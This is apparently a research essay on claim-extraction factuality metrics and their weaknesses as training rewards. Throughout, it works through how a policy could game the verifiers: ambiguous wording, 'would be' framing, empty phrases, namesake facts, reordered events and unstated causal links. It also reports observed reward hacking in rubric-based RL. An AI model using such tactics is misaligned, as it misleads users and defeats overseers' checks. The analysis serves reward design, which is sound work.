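> (S + q)/(C + 1 + K) > S/(C + K)

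which is the same as q > S/(C + K), or half the current score. With K = 20, the claim needs only a 27% chance of support. With K = 8, the answer already has full recall, so the claim can help only through precision and needs a chance of about 81%.

This is why dropped statements are a disadvantage only when the answer has fewer than K supported claims. A dropped sentence doesn't change the score, but it takes up space that a checkable claim could have used. Below K, such a claim can raise the score even if the model is unsure of it. The fern sentence gains very little, but a claim with an even chance of support would raise the score from 0.533 to 0.548. Once the answer has K supported claims, the model scores better by filling the remaining space with sentences the extractor ignores than with claims it is only fairly sure of.

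The target K does not discourage truisms, and it makes them more valuable when a response has fewer than K supported facts. In the table, adding the truism raises the score by 0.048 when K is 20 and by 0.011 when K is 8. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *CORE* that more countable facts do not always mean better recall.

VeriScore uses F1@K too. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of task, as the median number of claims across all the models' answers. It was 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, and 4 for FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short ones. On LongFact, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest precision of the 16 models, 90.8%, but its answers averaged only about ten sentences, so its F1@K was 64.7 out of 100, ahead of only three other models.

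On FreshQA, the target also penalised appropriately short answers. GPT-4o answered directly, averaged 3.39 claims and scored 58.2. Claude 3 Haiku added background, averaged 5.5 claims and scored 77.9, although a slightly smaller share of its claims had support (72.7% against 74.7%). Song and colleagues attribute the gap partly to length. Length can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o's precision was also lower when averaged answer by answer (67.9% against 75.3%).

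A median is a reasonable benchmark for comparing fixed answers. But if a trainer kept recalculating it from the policy's own answers instead of using a fixed K, a general drift towards vagueness would also lower the target, and the pressure to include facts would fade.

The definition of recall matters as much as the size of K. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a faster version of VeriScore, gives a formula that counts all verifiable claims towards K, including unsupported ones. With K = 20, the answer about Ilse Brandvoort would then score 0.615, and adding a verifiable but unsupported claim would raise this to 0.626. The change may be a notation error, but a reward that followed the formula literally would encourage fabrication in short answers.

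### VeriScore: only claims that evidence could settle

Song and colleagues wanted a metric for answers that mix facts with other kinds of writing. They define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that identify what it is about. The claim that Nvidia was founded in California in 1993 describes an event, and the claim that Westborough is a town in Massachusetts describes a state.

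VeriScore's extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time. Its input also includes up to three preceding sentences, one following sentence, and the user's question if there is one. This context lets it replace "she" or "the garden" with a name during extraction, without SAFE's separate rewriting step. It is prompted to leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. If nothing remains, it outputs "No verifiable claim."

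One example in the prompt is a sentence about the basketball player Kevin Garnett. It quotes him as saying "you can't get your youth back", adds that he meant it, and speculates that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The extractor should keep only the claim that Garnett said those words.

When Song and colleagues applied the extractor to GPT-4's answers, the number of claims varied sensibly with the task. It found 2.31 claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, 0.92 in answers to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 in stories.

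VeriScore also compared its extractor with SAFE's in a human study. Three annotators read 120 texts from eight sources, including Wikipedia, fiction and posts about personal disputes, and chose between the two methods' lists of claims for each text. In 360 judgements they preferred SAFE's list only 26 times, and 19 of those choices were hesitant. All three agreed on 99 of the texts.

The result is clear, but it depends on the question Song and colleagues asked. They wanted to know which list covered the verifiable content with the least unverifiable material, which is what they had designed VeriScore to do. They also ran SAFE without its relevance check, to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the tautologies. The study is good evidence that VeriScore filters out opinions and anecdotes, but it doesn't test whether the filter would still work on a model that had learned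 to evade it.

The annotators also disliked that SAFE counted the same information several times. From one statement about Longwood House, it extracted that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. As in the Collins example, this gives a single statement several chances to earn points.

GPT-4o matched the human annotators best when the prompt offered separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims. But VeriScore's published scores merge both into "unsupported", so they do not distinguish a false claim from one that the search failed to settle.

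### What 320 hand-checked claims imply

Of the 320 hand-checked claims in the VeriScore study, 55% were supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. In nearly all the inconclusive cases, some part of the claim had no evidence either way, and only seven claims had evidence on both sides.

With these shares, the four treatments of inconclusive claims give very different scores for the same text.

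| Treatment of the 135 inconclusive claims | Share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Count as unsupported | 55.0% |
| Half credit | 76.1% |
| Leave out | 95.1% |
| Let pass | 97.2% |

By comparison, if inconclusive claims count as unsupported, leaving out the nine contradicted ones raises the score only from 55.0% to 56.6%.

This imbalance carries over to the reward. If the reward penalises inconclusive claims, most penalties fall on statements that nobody has shown to be false. If it doesn't penalise them, as in contradiction-only scoring, only about one claim in 36 lowers the score, and the model learns nothing from the others about which details it made up.

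The claims that were too general to check included "Martha had passed away", which does not identify Martha. Song and colleagues later found more examples among claims from GPT-4o's answers. One was that missiles stay within the atmosphere for most or all of their flight, which does not specify the type of missile. Another was that Germany was maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing world.

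All of these had passed the extraction step. The prompt excludes opinion, advice and fiction, but not vague sentences about the world. It also calls for the necessary names and dates, which the extractor cannot supply if the answer never gave them. Similarly, Rajendhran and colleagues found that about 10% of the claims extracted by the model they trained to imitate VeriScore were unverifiable because the answer had left out a detail such as a name or date.

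Better searching might settle some of the inconclusive claims, but a small follow-up suggests it would settle few. Song and colleagues picked 15 of these claims at random and read the full web pages behind the search results. Two claims weren't specific enough to verify, and a page confirmed one. They searched further for the other 12 and found only a weak contradiction of one.

The proportions also depend on the task. In the FActScore sample of unsupported facts, 13 of 30 directly contradicted a Wikipedia sentence. In the VeriScore study, 9 of 144 unsupported claims contradicted the evidence. FActScore's annotators checked biographies and could read whole Wikipedia pages, while VeriScore's checked claims from more varied answers and worked from search snippets. Of the claims a reward treats as unsupported, a larger share would therefore probably be real contradictions if it scores biographies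 than if it scores answers to general questions.

All the answers in the VeriScore study came from models released by mid-2024. *VeriFastScore* reports somewhat newer figures, based on labels that the VeriScore program assigned automatically. On the prompts from the original VeriScore study, the program labelled 68% of claims supported and 32% unsupported. On a new set of prompts, answered by GPT-4o and four small open models from 2024 or earlier, the shares were 59% and 41%. Because there are only two labels, these figures don't show how many of the unsupported claims were false.

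The results suggest that unsupported claims remained common, though the automatic labels contain errors. One of the researchers reviewed 401 claims from the faster model and estimated that 8.5% were mislabelled. About three quarters of those errors were claims wrongly marked as supported, often because the evidence was about a similar topic or matched only part of the claim. Such a verifier would tend to favour general statements, since almost any page on the subject partly matches them.

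### Fair to the text, or safe as an incentive

Dropping unverifiable text is most justified when the user asked for that text. Suppose someone asks how to grow ferns indoors, and the answer contains six supported facts and six tips, such as "water them in the morning". Precision is 6/6 if the extractor drops the tips, but 6/12 if it sends them to a verifier that finds no support. The second score is not a useful measure of the model's knowledge, and using it as a reward would discourage the advice the user wanted.

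F1@K brings back some of this unfairness for whole answers, because an answer with no supported claims scores zero. Song and colleagues' rule set K at 1 for the story-writing task, so a story with one incidental true fact and no other checkable claims would get a perfect score, while a story with no facts would get zero. The 16 models averaged between 1.9 and 13.3 out of 100 on this task. Song and colleagues left these results out of their main ranking because the task doesn't ask for facts. Anyone using the score as a reward would need a similar exclusion, or the model would learn to add encyclopedia facts to its stories.

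The case against dropping unverifiable statements is that a model in training can disguise risky claims as exempt text. VeriScore's prompt makes this easier because it identifies exempt sentences partly by their form, treating "would be" as a sign of a hypothetical. A model could write "It would be fair to call her the first woman to sell Dutch ferns in Ghent." This claim is checkable and possibly false, but an extractor that follows the prompt closely might skip it. Song and colleagues' results can't rule this out, since they used VeriScore to evaluate the 16 models and not to train them. FActScore checks every statement, so it offers no such exemption, but it also penalizes harmless opinions.

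A reward that drops unverifiable claims needs something else to keep the model stating facts during training. A recall target, K, can do this only while it is higher than the number of supported claims the model already produces. For example, if an answer has 25 claims, 20 of them supported, and K is 32, another verifiable claim raises the expected score if it has more than a 35% chance of being supported. If K is 20, the chance has to be about 80%, and below that the model does better to offer an opinion, which isn't scored.

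## Claimify: leaving out sentences whose meaning cannot be settled

VeriScore leaves out text that makes no factual claim, but a sentence can make a factual claim and still be too ambiguous to check. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research that leaves such sentences out. To their knowledge, it was the first to do so. Earlier extractors either did not account for ambiguity or relied on the surrounding text always resolving it.

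### From selection to separate claims

Claimify takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences and puts each sentence through up to three stages. Each stage uses a language model with a different prompt.

Claimify's Selection stage filters for specific, verifiable content. The model receives each sentence with up to five sentences of context on either side, and can keep it, discard it, or rewrite it without its unverifiable parts. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, Selection removes the phrase "mind blowing speeds" from a sentence about a neutron star but keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second. It discards a sentence about the many archaeological discoveries that have changed our understanding of history, because the sentence names none of them. Selection therefore removes much of the vague text before Claimify checks for ambiguity.

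Rewriting can also make a claim easier to support. The Selection prompt turns a "pivotal role in Project Green" into "a role". A fact-checker has good reason to cut a word that nobody can test. In a reward, though, the policy would earn the same credit with or without "pivotal", so the exaggeration would go unpenalized.

In the next stage, disambiguation, the model looks for words that could refer to more than one thing, as in "They will update the policy next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. It then predicts whether a group of readers, given the question and the five preceding sentences, would agree on the meaning. If they probably would, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated", and Claimify extracts nothing from it. Under the prompt's instructions, vagueness does not count as ambiguity, so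 a sentence about people "involved in" the "early days" of a company passes this stage.

Selection and Disambiguation each run three times, and a sentence moves on only if it passes at least two of the runs. Finally, Decomposition splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own. It puts anything inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

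### One sentence kept, one lost

In one example from the Disambiguation prompt, a user asks about the history of TurboCorp, an invented firm. One sentence reports that John Smith, an early employee, moved into management in 2010, and the next reads "At the time, he led the company's operations and finance teams." Readers would agree on what "at the time", "he" and "the company" refer to, so the sentence becomes "In 2010, John Smith led TurboCorp's operations and finance teams." Decomposition then produces one claim about the operations team and another about the finance team.

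Microsoft's blog post *Claimify* gives an example of a sentence that remains ambiguous even in context. In an answer about emerging markets, GPT-4o wrote that the U.N. "found that the resulting contaminated water caused many residents to fall ill", and ended the sentence with "highlighting the need for improved water management". The context shows that the water became contaminated after flooding in Derna, Libya, and that the residents lived there. It does not show whether the U.N. drew the conclusion about water management or GPT-4o added it.

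Claimify therefore set aside the whole sentence. Both readings include the U.N.'s finding about the illness, which a fact-checker could look up, but the verifier never received it. Claimify would have kept that finding if it had extracted whatever the readings have in common. The sentence still influenced later claims. When the answer went on to mention "similar challenges" in Afghanistan and Sudan, Claimify extracted claims that both countries had experienced challenges related to contaminated water.

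This rule can hide errors. The invented biography of Ilse Brandvoort includes the sentence "She opened the town's fern garden in 1894 and ran it with her sister Clara until she died in 1912." If Claimify's model predicted that readers would disagree about who died, Claimify would drop the whole sentence, including the opening date, which a newspaper contradicts. Suppose the reward also drops every other unresolved claim. With the opening date included, the answer has two supported claims out of three. Under Claimify it has two out of two, a perfect score despite a known error. If the opening date were in a separate sentence, Claimify would keep it and the error would lower the score.

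### How it compares with other extractors

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot wrote from web search results. Three annotators marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Of the sentences used in the final comparison, 63% did.

Claimify set aside 2.4% of sentences as ambiguous when run with DeepSeek-V3, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 5.4% with Mistral Large. The answers were the same each time, so the difference comes from how the models classified the sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how often those classifications were correct, and leave methods for doing so to future work.

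The Claimify paper compared its method with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, which splits and clarifies sentences in a single prompt. The table gives the results in per cent, with GPT-4o running all four methods.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements kept out | Claims with no harmful loss of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 |
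| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 | 78.3 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 | 78.4 |

The first column of figures measures entailment, meaning that a claim must be true if the source text is true. The gap between Claimify and VeriScore in this column is not statistically significant.

The two middle columns measure coverage, meaning what an extractor misses and what it wrongly includes. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." An extractor might correctly identify this sentence as factual but return only the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, which lose both numbers and keep an opinion. To catch such failures, a language model split each sentence into separate pieces of information, called elements, and checked which of them appeared in the claims.

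VeriScore missed 44% of the verifiable elements, so a reward built on it might leave a similar share of an answer's facts unchecked. SAFE and DnD captured about as many verifiable elements as Claimify or more, but they also kept most of the unverifiable material. Claimify was the only method that did well at both capturing what could be verified and leaving out what could not.

The comparison slightly favors Claimify, because Metropolitansky and Larson excluded the sentences it had set aside as ambiguous. With GPT-4o, Claimify set aside about one sentence for every eighteen that the annotators judged factual. If the excluded sentences contained a typical number of verifiable elements, and each element counted as a miss, Claimify would have captured roughly 83% instead of 87.6%, which is still far above VeriScore.

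The last column concerns decontextualisation, or whether a claim still means the same thing on its own. Suppose an answer reports that John Smith supported government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor returns only "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find that he opposes healthcare regulation, and the verifier would then reject a claim that was true in context. Metropolitansky and Larson tested for this by writing a fuller version of each claim, searching for evidence on both versions and comparing the verdicts.

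Claimify's lead on this test was only about two points with Google, and with Bing its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant. For a reward, it matters more that leaving out context gained support for a claim somewhat more often than it lost it. With Google, 6.5% of Claimify's claims had support only in the shorter form, and 5.0% only in the fuller form. The other three extractors showed the same pattern with both search engines.

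### Sound for checking, risky for training

A fact-checker is right not to guess which meaning of an ambiguous sentence the writer intended. It may end up judging a claim the writer never meant to make, and could mark a true sentence as false or a false one as true. Reporting that the sentence is ambiguous is accurate, and interested readers can go back to the text.

A policy in training can respond to that decision. Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify only on finished answers, so what follows is inference.

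As in the earlier worked example, leaving a doubtful claim unscored protects precision. Claimify drops whole sentences, so the advantage grows with the number of doubtful claims in the sentence. Suppose an answer has 10 claims and 8 points, and unresolved claims count as false. Adding a clear sentence with three claims, each with a 30% chance of support, lowers expected precision from 0.8 to 8.9/13, or 0.685. If the sentence is instead ambiguous enough that Claimify drops it, precision stays at 0.8. If all three claims were certain to be supported, the clear sentence would raise precision to 0.846.

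The policy therefore does best by being clear when it is sure and ambiguous when it is not. Hedging is similar, but a hedge warns the reader that the writer is unsure, while an ambiguous sentence often doesn't, because the reader can settle on one meaning without noticing the other.

A policy would have little trouble finding the necessary wording. The U.N. sentence failed because of a final clause beginning with "highlighting", and Metropolitansky and Larson give several similar examples in which it is unclear whether the writer or someone in the sentence drew the conclusion. A policy might write, "A collector in Ghent recorded that she sold him 212 pressed ferns, highlighting the fame of Dutch growers." If Claimify's model could not determine who was highlighting the growers' fame, it would leave out the whole sentence, and the sale would go unchecked.

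There are reasons to doubt that this would go far. Selection often removes such a clause before the Disambiguation stage, as it did with a remark that Islamic calligraphy reflects the diversity and creativity of a civilisation. Ambiguous sentences are also uncommon in ordinary answers, so training would have few to reinforce at first. And Claimify labels every sentence it sets aside, so trainers who used the same model to run Claimify throughout could easily notice if the labelled share rose well above its starting level.

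### People disagree about the line too

Careful people disagree about which sentences to leave out, so better models may not settle the question. In *AFaCTA*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) had two experts decide which sentences in speeches by US state governors contained a verifiable fact. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On tweets about COVID-19, it was 0.58.

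The experts reasonably counted a statement as verifiable if it was specific enough to guide a fact-checker. "Birmingham is small" is too vague, while "Birmingham is small in population compared to London" is specific enough. "Birmingham is small compared to London" falls in between, because it doesn't specify whether to compare area or population.

Political speech contains many sentences like that last one. A governor said, "I promised that our roads would be the envy of the nation." Ni and colleagues leaned towards calling this verifiable, since it is a pledge about infrastructure and roads can be compared between states. Another speaker claimed that evil acts in familiar places had made people feel less safe. Ni and colleagues considered this hard to verify because it implies that particular events happened but doesn't identify them. Both decisions are defensible, but I could imagine equally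 careful experts deciding the opposite in each case.

The annotation form had a "Maybe" option, but anyone who chose it had to say which way they leaned. The experts debated their remaining disagreements until they agreed on a single label for each sentence. Single labels are convenient for training a classifier, but they don't show which sentences were close calls.

Ni and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge each sentence using three lines of reasoning, including one that argued both sides. All three agreed on 49% of the sentences, and GPT-4 matched the final labels on 98.5% of those. On the rest, it matched 74.6% of the labels, compared with 90.8% for the experts. Current models would presumably do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Still, an extractor's errors are likely to be concentrated in borderline sentences, where a policy would gain most from putting its doubtful claims.

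Annotators can disagree about a claim even when its wording is clear. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied one-sentence claims that a language model had written about conversations between customers and call-centre agents. Two annotators checked the claims against the transcripts and reached a kappa of only 0.28. Detailed instructions to check each part of a claim separately raised it to 0.58.

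Much of the remaining disagreement was about feelings and causes. In one conversation, a customer was "concerned" that an insurance card had not arrived, and the annotators disagreed about whether this supported a claim that the customer was frustrated. In another, a customer was happy with a new plan's coverage but also seemed to be moving house. Some annotators accepted that the customer chose the plan for its coverage, while others thought the move was a more likely reason.

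Shin and colleagues excluded 31 claims about sentiment and 53 about relations such as cause and effect, and kept 410 in their benchmark. Agreement rose to 0.82, partly because they had removed the cases that people disagreed about. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, which needs right answers, but a reward that made them would leave a model's claims about motives and causes unchecked, and biographies contain many of these.

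### What to do instead of leaving the sentence out

A reward could score each plausible reading and give the sentence the lowest score. The sentence about 1912 would then count as false, because one of its two readings is false. The reward could instead average the scores, or accept the sentence if any reading has support.

These rules create different incentives. The answer in the earlier example had ten claims and 8 points. If the model added an eleventh claim and stated it clearly, the claim would have a 60% chance of being supported. An ambiguous version would have two readings, each with an independent 60% chance of support.

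| Version and rule | Expected precision |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.782 |
| Ambiguous, left out | 0.800 |
| Ambiguous, lowest reading counts | 0.760 |
| Ambiguous, average of readings | 0.782 |
| Ambiguous, any supported reading counts | 0.804 |

Only the lowest-reading rule makes the ambiguous version score worse than the clear one here. Under averaging, though, if one reading is more likely to be supported than the other, the policy can still raise its expected score by stating that reading clearly, because the average of two unequal scores is below the higher one. Averaging also avoids giving the policy two points for one sentence when both readings are true, which would happen if each reading counted as a separate claim.

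Scoring a sentence by its lowest-scoring reading can penalize it for a meaning that no person would consider. Almost any sentence has some strained second meaning, and a model told to look for one will probably find it. The policy might then learn to write like a contract, repeating every name to rule out such readings. Claimify's test helps, since the reward could count only readings that a fair number of readers would adopt. Each extra reading would still need its own search.

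The remaining option is to ask the writer. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's 2020 report on debate experiments describes cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other, as a response to evasive answers. A model can be questioned this way during training, unlike the writer of an old newspaper article. The program could ask, "Who died in 1912?", and send the clarified claim to the verifier. If only 2% to 5% of sentences needed a question, this would add little work.

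The program should ask the question before the search, because a policy that had already seen the evidence could choose the reading that the evidence supports. The program could also ask several separate copies of the policy. If half the copies answered "Ilse" and half "Clara", the policy probably had no settled meaning to report, and the sentence should not earn credit for either reading.

Even an early and consistent reply can be biased toward the reading that is more likely to pass, because training would reward the policy for choosing it. The policy might reliably answer "Clara" while most readers of the original sentence think of Ilse. The verifier would then approve a different claim from the one those readers understood. Putting the clarification in the answer itself would fix this, since the user would read the same claim that the verifier checked.

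## Wording that misleads the splitter or the checker

A sentence that reaches the verifier can also get the wrong score because of its wording. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added short phrases with no factual content to summaries and measured how the scores changed. They tested evaluation metrics that compare a summary with its source document, and did not use them as training rewards.

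### Phrases that raise a score

To find phrases that might raise a summary's score, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in each metric's top-scoring fifth of summaries. This led them to "the document discusses", which isn't a complete sentence. They also wrote a phrase asserting that the summary agrees with the document. They scored each phrase alone and at the end of a real summary, and compared both scores with the original summary's score.

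| Metric | Method | Phrase alone | Phrase at the end of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | model of whether one text follows from another | up by more than 0.2 | up by 0.1 to 0.15 |
| UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck | models trained to score consistency | up by more than 0.2 | up by 0.1 to 0.15 |
| QuestEval | questions answered from both texts | not inflated | not inflated |
| ChatGPT-DA | a prompt to GPT-4o-mini | hardly any change | hardly any change |

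Single cases can be more extreme than the averages. MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a claim that water has a "structural memory", and 0.49 to the same claim followed by "The document discusses." Ramprasad and Wallace picked that example by hand, so the averages are a better guide. Still, a rise of 0.1 to 0.15 is about what the metrics gave when people corrected real errors in a summary, except for SummaC-Conv, which gave no increase for corrections.

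The phrases had little effect on QuestEval's scores, but corrections did not meaningfully improve them either, so this is not much of an advantage. ChatGPT-DA's scores did respond to corrections, but its underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes relied on prior knowledge rather than the source document. When the document contradicted common knowledge, ChatGPT-DA scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary documents.

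Wording can also lower the score of a true statement. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave sentences lower scores after Ramprasad and Wallace rephrased them with a "not" without changing the meaning.

A claim extractor such as VeriScore's should discard "the document discusses" because it contains no claim. The phrase would be more likely to mislead a reward that passes whole answers to a small trained checker.

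### True facts about two people

Extracting claims does not help when every claim is true but the claims are about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-2-13b-chat. The biography combines the birth year of a swimmer named Dick Hanley (1936) with the death year of another Dick Hanley, who was known for American football (1970). Wikipedia supports each fact, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, although no such man existed.

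Replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley" doesn't solve the problem, because the name is ambiguous too. Claimify might also miss this ambiguity, because it sets aside sentences whose meaning readers would disagree about, and readers of this biography would agree that it describes one man.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages per name and asked for a biography. Annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models, using both FActScore and a corrected version called D-FActScore.

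| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People the facts belong to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

D-FActScore groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Llama drops from second place to last under this rule. It tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept its individual facts accurate, but it rarely made clear that those facts were about different people.

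The automatic version, which uses GPT-3.5 to group the facts and ChatGPT to check them, measures a gap of 8.9 points between Llama's two scores, while the annotators found 16.4. A reward built on it would miss much of the problem, though a current model would probably do better. The method also needs a separate page for each person, and Chiang and Lee acknowledge that on the open web a program would first have to work out which pages describe the same person.

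Training gives a model the strongest incentive to use facts about a namesake when the person it is writing about is obscure. If the botanist Ilse Brandvoort had a famous namesake, facts about the namesake would be much easier to support than facts about the botanist.

### True events in a false order

A story about one person can mislead in a similar way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark whose false texts contain only true events. In its example, Mike is violent, then he and Amy break up, and then she goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

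The false texts were made from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in order, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, instructed to write each event as happening after the ones before it. At the easiest of four difficulty levels, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, and at the hardest, 5% to 15% are. People checked 200 of the false texts and found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

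Zheng and colleagues measured detection with AUC-ROC, the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen true text above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, and the best existing method that checks a text piece by piece reached 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% when it compared the whole text with the source. FActScore used the same model in this test, so splitting the text lost nearly 14 points.

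Their repair, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks both. A language model then arranges the supported events twice, in the order of the source and in the order of the answer. The score is

> DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where E is the share of events that are supported, D is the share of descriptions that are supported, and α is the proportion of all the facts that are events. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs whose order differs between the two lists.

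DoveScore reached 65.3%, about 15 points above FActScore but only one point above asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text. At the hardest level, it scored slightly below that simpler method (57.9% against 58.6%).

The formula also barely penalises swapping two neighbouring events, even when their order is important. Suppose an answer has six events and four descriptions, all supported. Swapping two neighbouring events changes the order of one pair out of 15, so the score falls from 1 to 0.96. A wrong date on one event would lower it to 0.90, even if the date hardly matters and the swap changes who appears to be to blame.

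Dates limit this kind of deception because a reader who sees a year beside each event can work out the order. A model that leaves out dates gives fewer details that could be wrong and can more easily suggest a false sequence.

### When splitting removes the "because"

The splitter can also drop a false connection that a sentence states openly. Suppose the model writes, "Haarlem's fern garden closed in 1913 because Clara Brandvoort had died the year before." A newspaper confirms the closure and a death notice confirms the death, but the town's records show that the council closed the garden to build a tram line.

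If the answer already has ten claims and eight of them are supported, its precision is 0.8. The effect of the new sentence depends on how the extractor splits it.

| Treatment of the link | Claims supported in the sentence | Precision of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, leaving only the closure and the death | 2 of 2 | 0.833 |
| Counted as a third claim | 2 of 3 | 0.769 |
| Kept inside a single claim | 0 of 1 | 0.727 |

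If the extractor drops the link, the false explanation raises the score as much as two plain sentences about the closure and the death would. Extracting a single claim avoids this but can also penalise a true explanation. If Clara's death really had closed the garden but no document recorded the reason, a reward that penalises inconclusive claims would still give 0.727, and the model would score higher by giving only the two dates. Counting the link separately is a compromise, but stating it still raises the expected score only if it has more than an 83% chance of being supported.

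Splitting can also make a true statement look false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses a sentence that gives the population of France as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. If the splitter keeps the number but drops the exclusion, the claim conflicts with any source that counts those departments.

Their method, TriQua, stores a core statement and attaches the time, place, cause or condition as separate qualifiers. The verifier checks them all together and marks any part that is wrong. The core counts as one unit and so does each qualifier, so the fern garden sentence would score two out of three, as in the middle row of the table.

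On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores were closer to human scores than VeriScore's, with an average error of 0.082 against 0.090 in the main test. But those human scores came from FActScore's annotations, which judge each small fact separately. The comparison therefore shows that TriQua counts facts well, but gives little evidence of whether it catches a false "because".

Other pipelines address the problem with instructions. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to list causal, temporal and comparative relations before it splits a sentence. The splitting procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) includes a step that restores such relations. Both approaches are sensible, but they depend on a language model following the instruction. The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information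 Integrity* (2026) found no criterion in the work it covered that would guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

Even a guarantee of that kind would not cover what a sentence only implies. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence about John and Marilyn's fight and break-up. If John had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence fits the facts but misleads, because it implies that the fight caused the break-up. An extractor cannot preserve that causal claim, since the sentence never states it.

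### Whether current verifiers check the link

Keeping the link in the claim helps only if the verifier checks that link. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verification Fails*, using scientific claims about clinical trials, tables and charts. Ordinary false claims in such benchmarks contain one obvious error, such as a changed number. To create harder ones, GPT-5-mini started from a true claim, mapped out the facts behind it and how they combined, and corrupted one of the combinations while keeping every individual fact true. People then removed claims that were ambiguous or had accidentally come out true, leaving about 200 for each type of evidence.

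The table gives the percentage of false claims that three of the models rejected, first for ordinary false claims and then for the harder ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |

The best models still rejected most of the harder claims, so this failure is much smaller than FActScore's on MontageLie. But they did so partly by rejecting more claims of every kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 52.6% of the true claims about charts, and GPT-5.4 only 55.9%. Used as a reward, either model would often penalise correct statements about how facts are related.

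Liu, Rao and colleagues also gave the models a list of the relevant individual facts, but this did not consistently improve results. Explaining how the facts combined did help, and when the models were also given the final conclusion, they came close to a perfect score on clinical trials and tables. This suggests that the models struggle to combine facts, a step that a claim-by-claim check leaves out. Telling Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every part of a claim and require support for each made it stricter, but it also rejected more true claims.

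### What training has found without prompting

No published training run appears to show a policy learning to add empty phrases, reorder events or invent causal links under a claim-level factuality reward. The confusion in Chiang and Lee's study came from search results about several people, and the false texts in MontageLie came from deliberate shuffling.

Outside factuality, policies have learned on their own to use empty wording. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run on reasoning tasks in which the policy's responses collapsed into openers such as "Solution", which the judge accepted as correct answers.

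In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, rewarding them for the number of checklist items a verifier judged each answer to meet. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models whether the model in training deserved the credit it had newly gained on checklist items. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of these items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

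In 33% of the wrongly credited cases, the item required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier, much like the fern garden sentence without its "because". These proportions barely changed during training or between the two verifiers. The policies seem to have exploited errors the verifiers already made, so a verifier's mistakes on ordinary answers may predict fairly well what a policy will learn to exploit.

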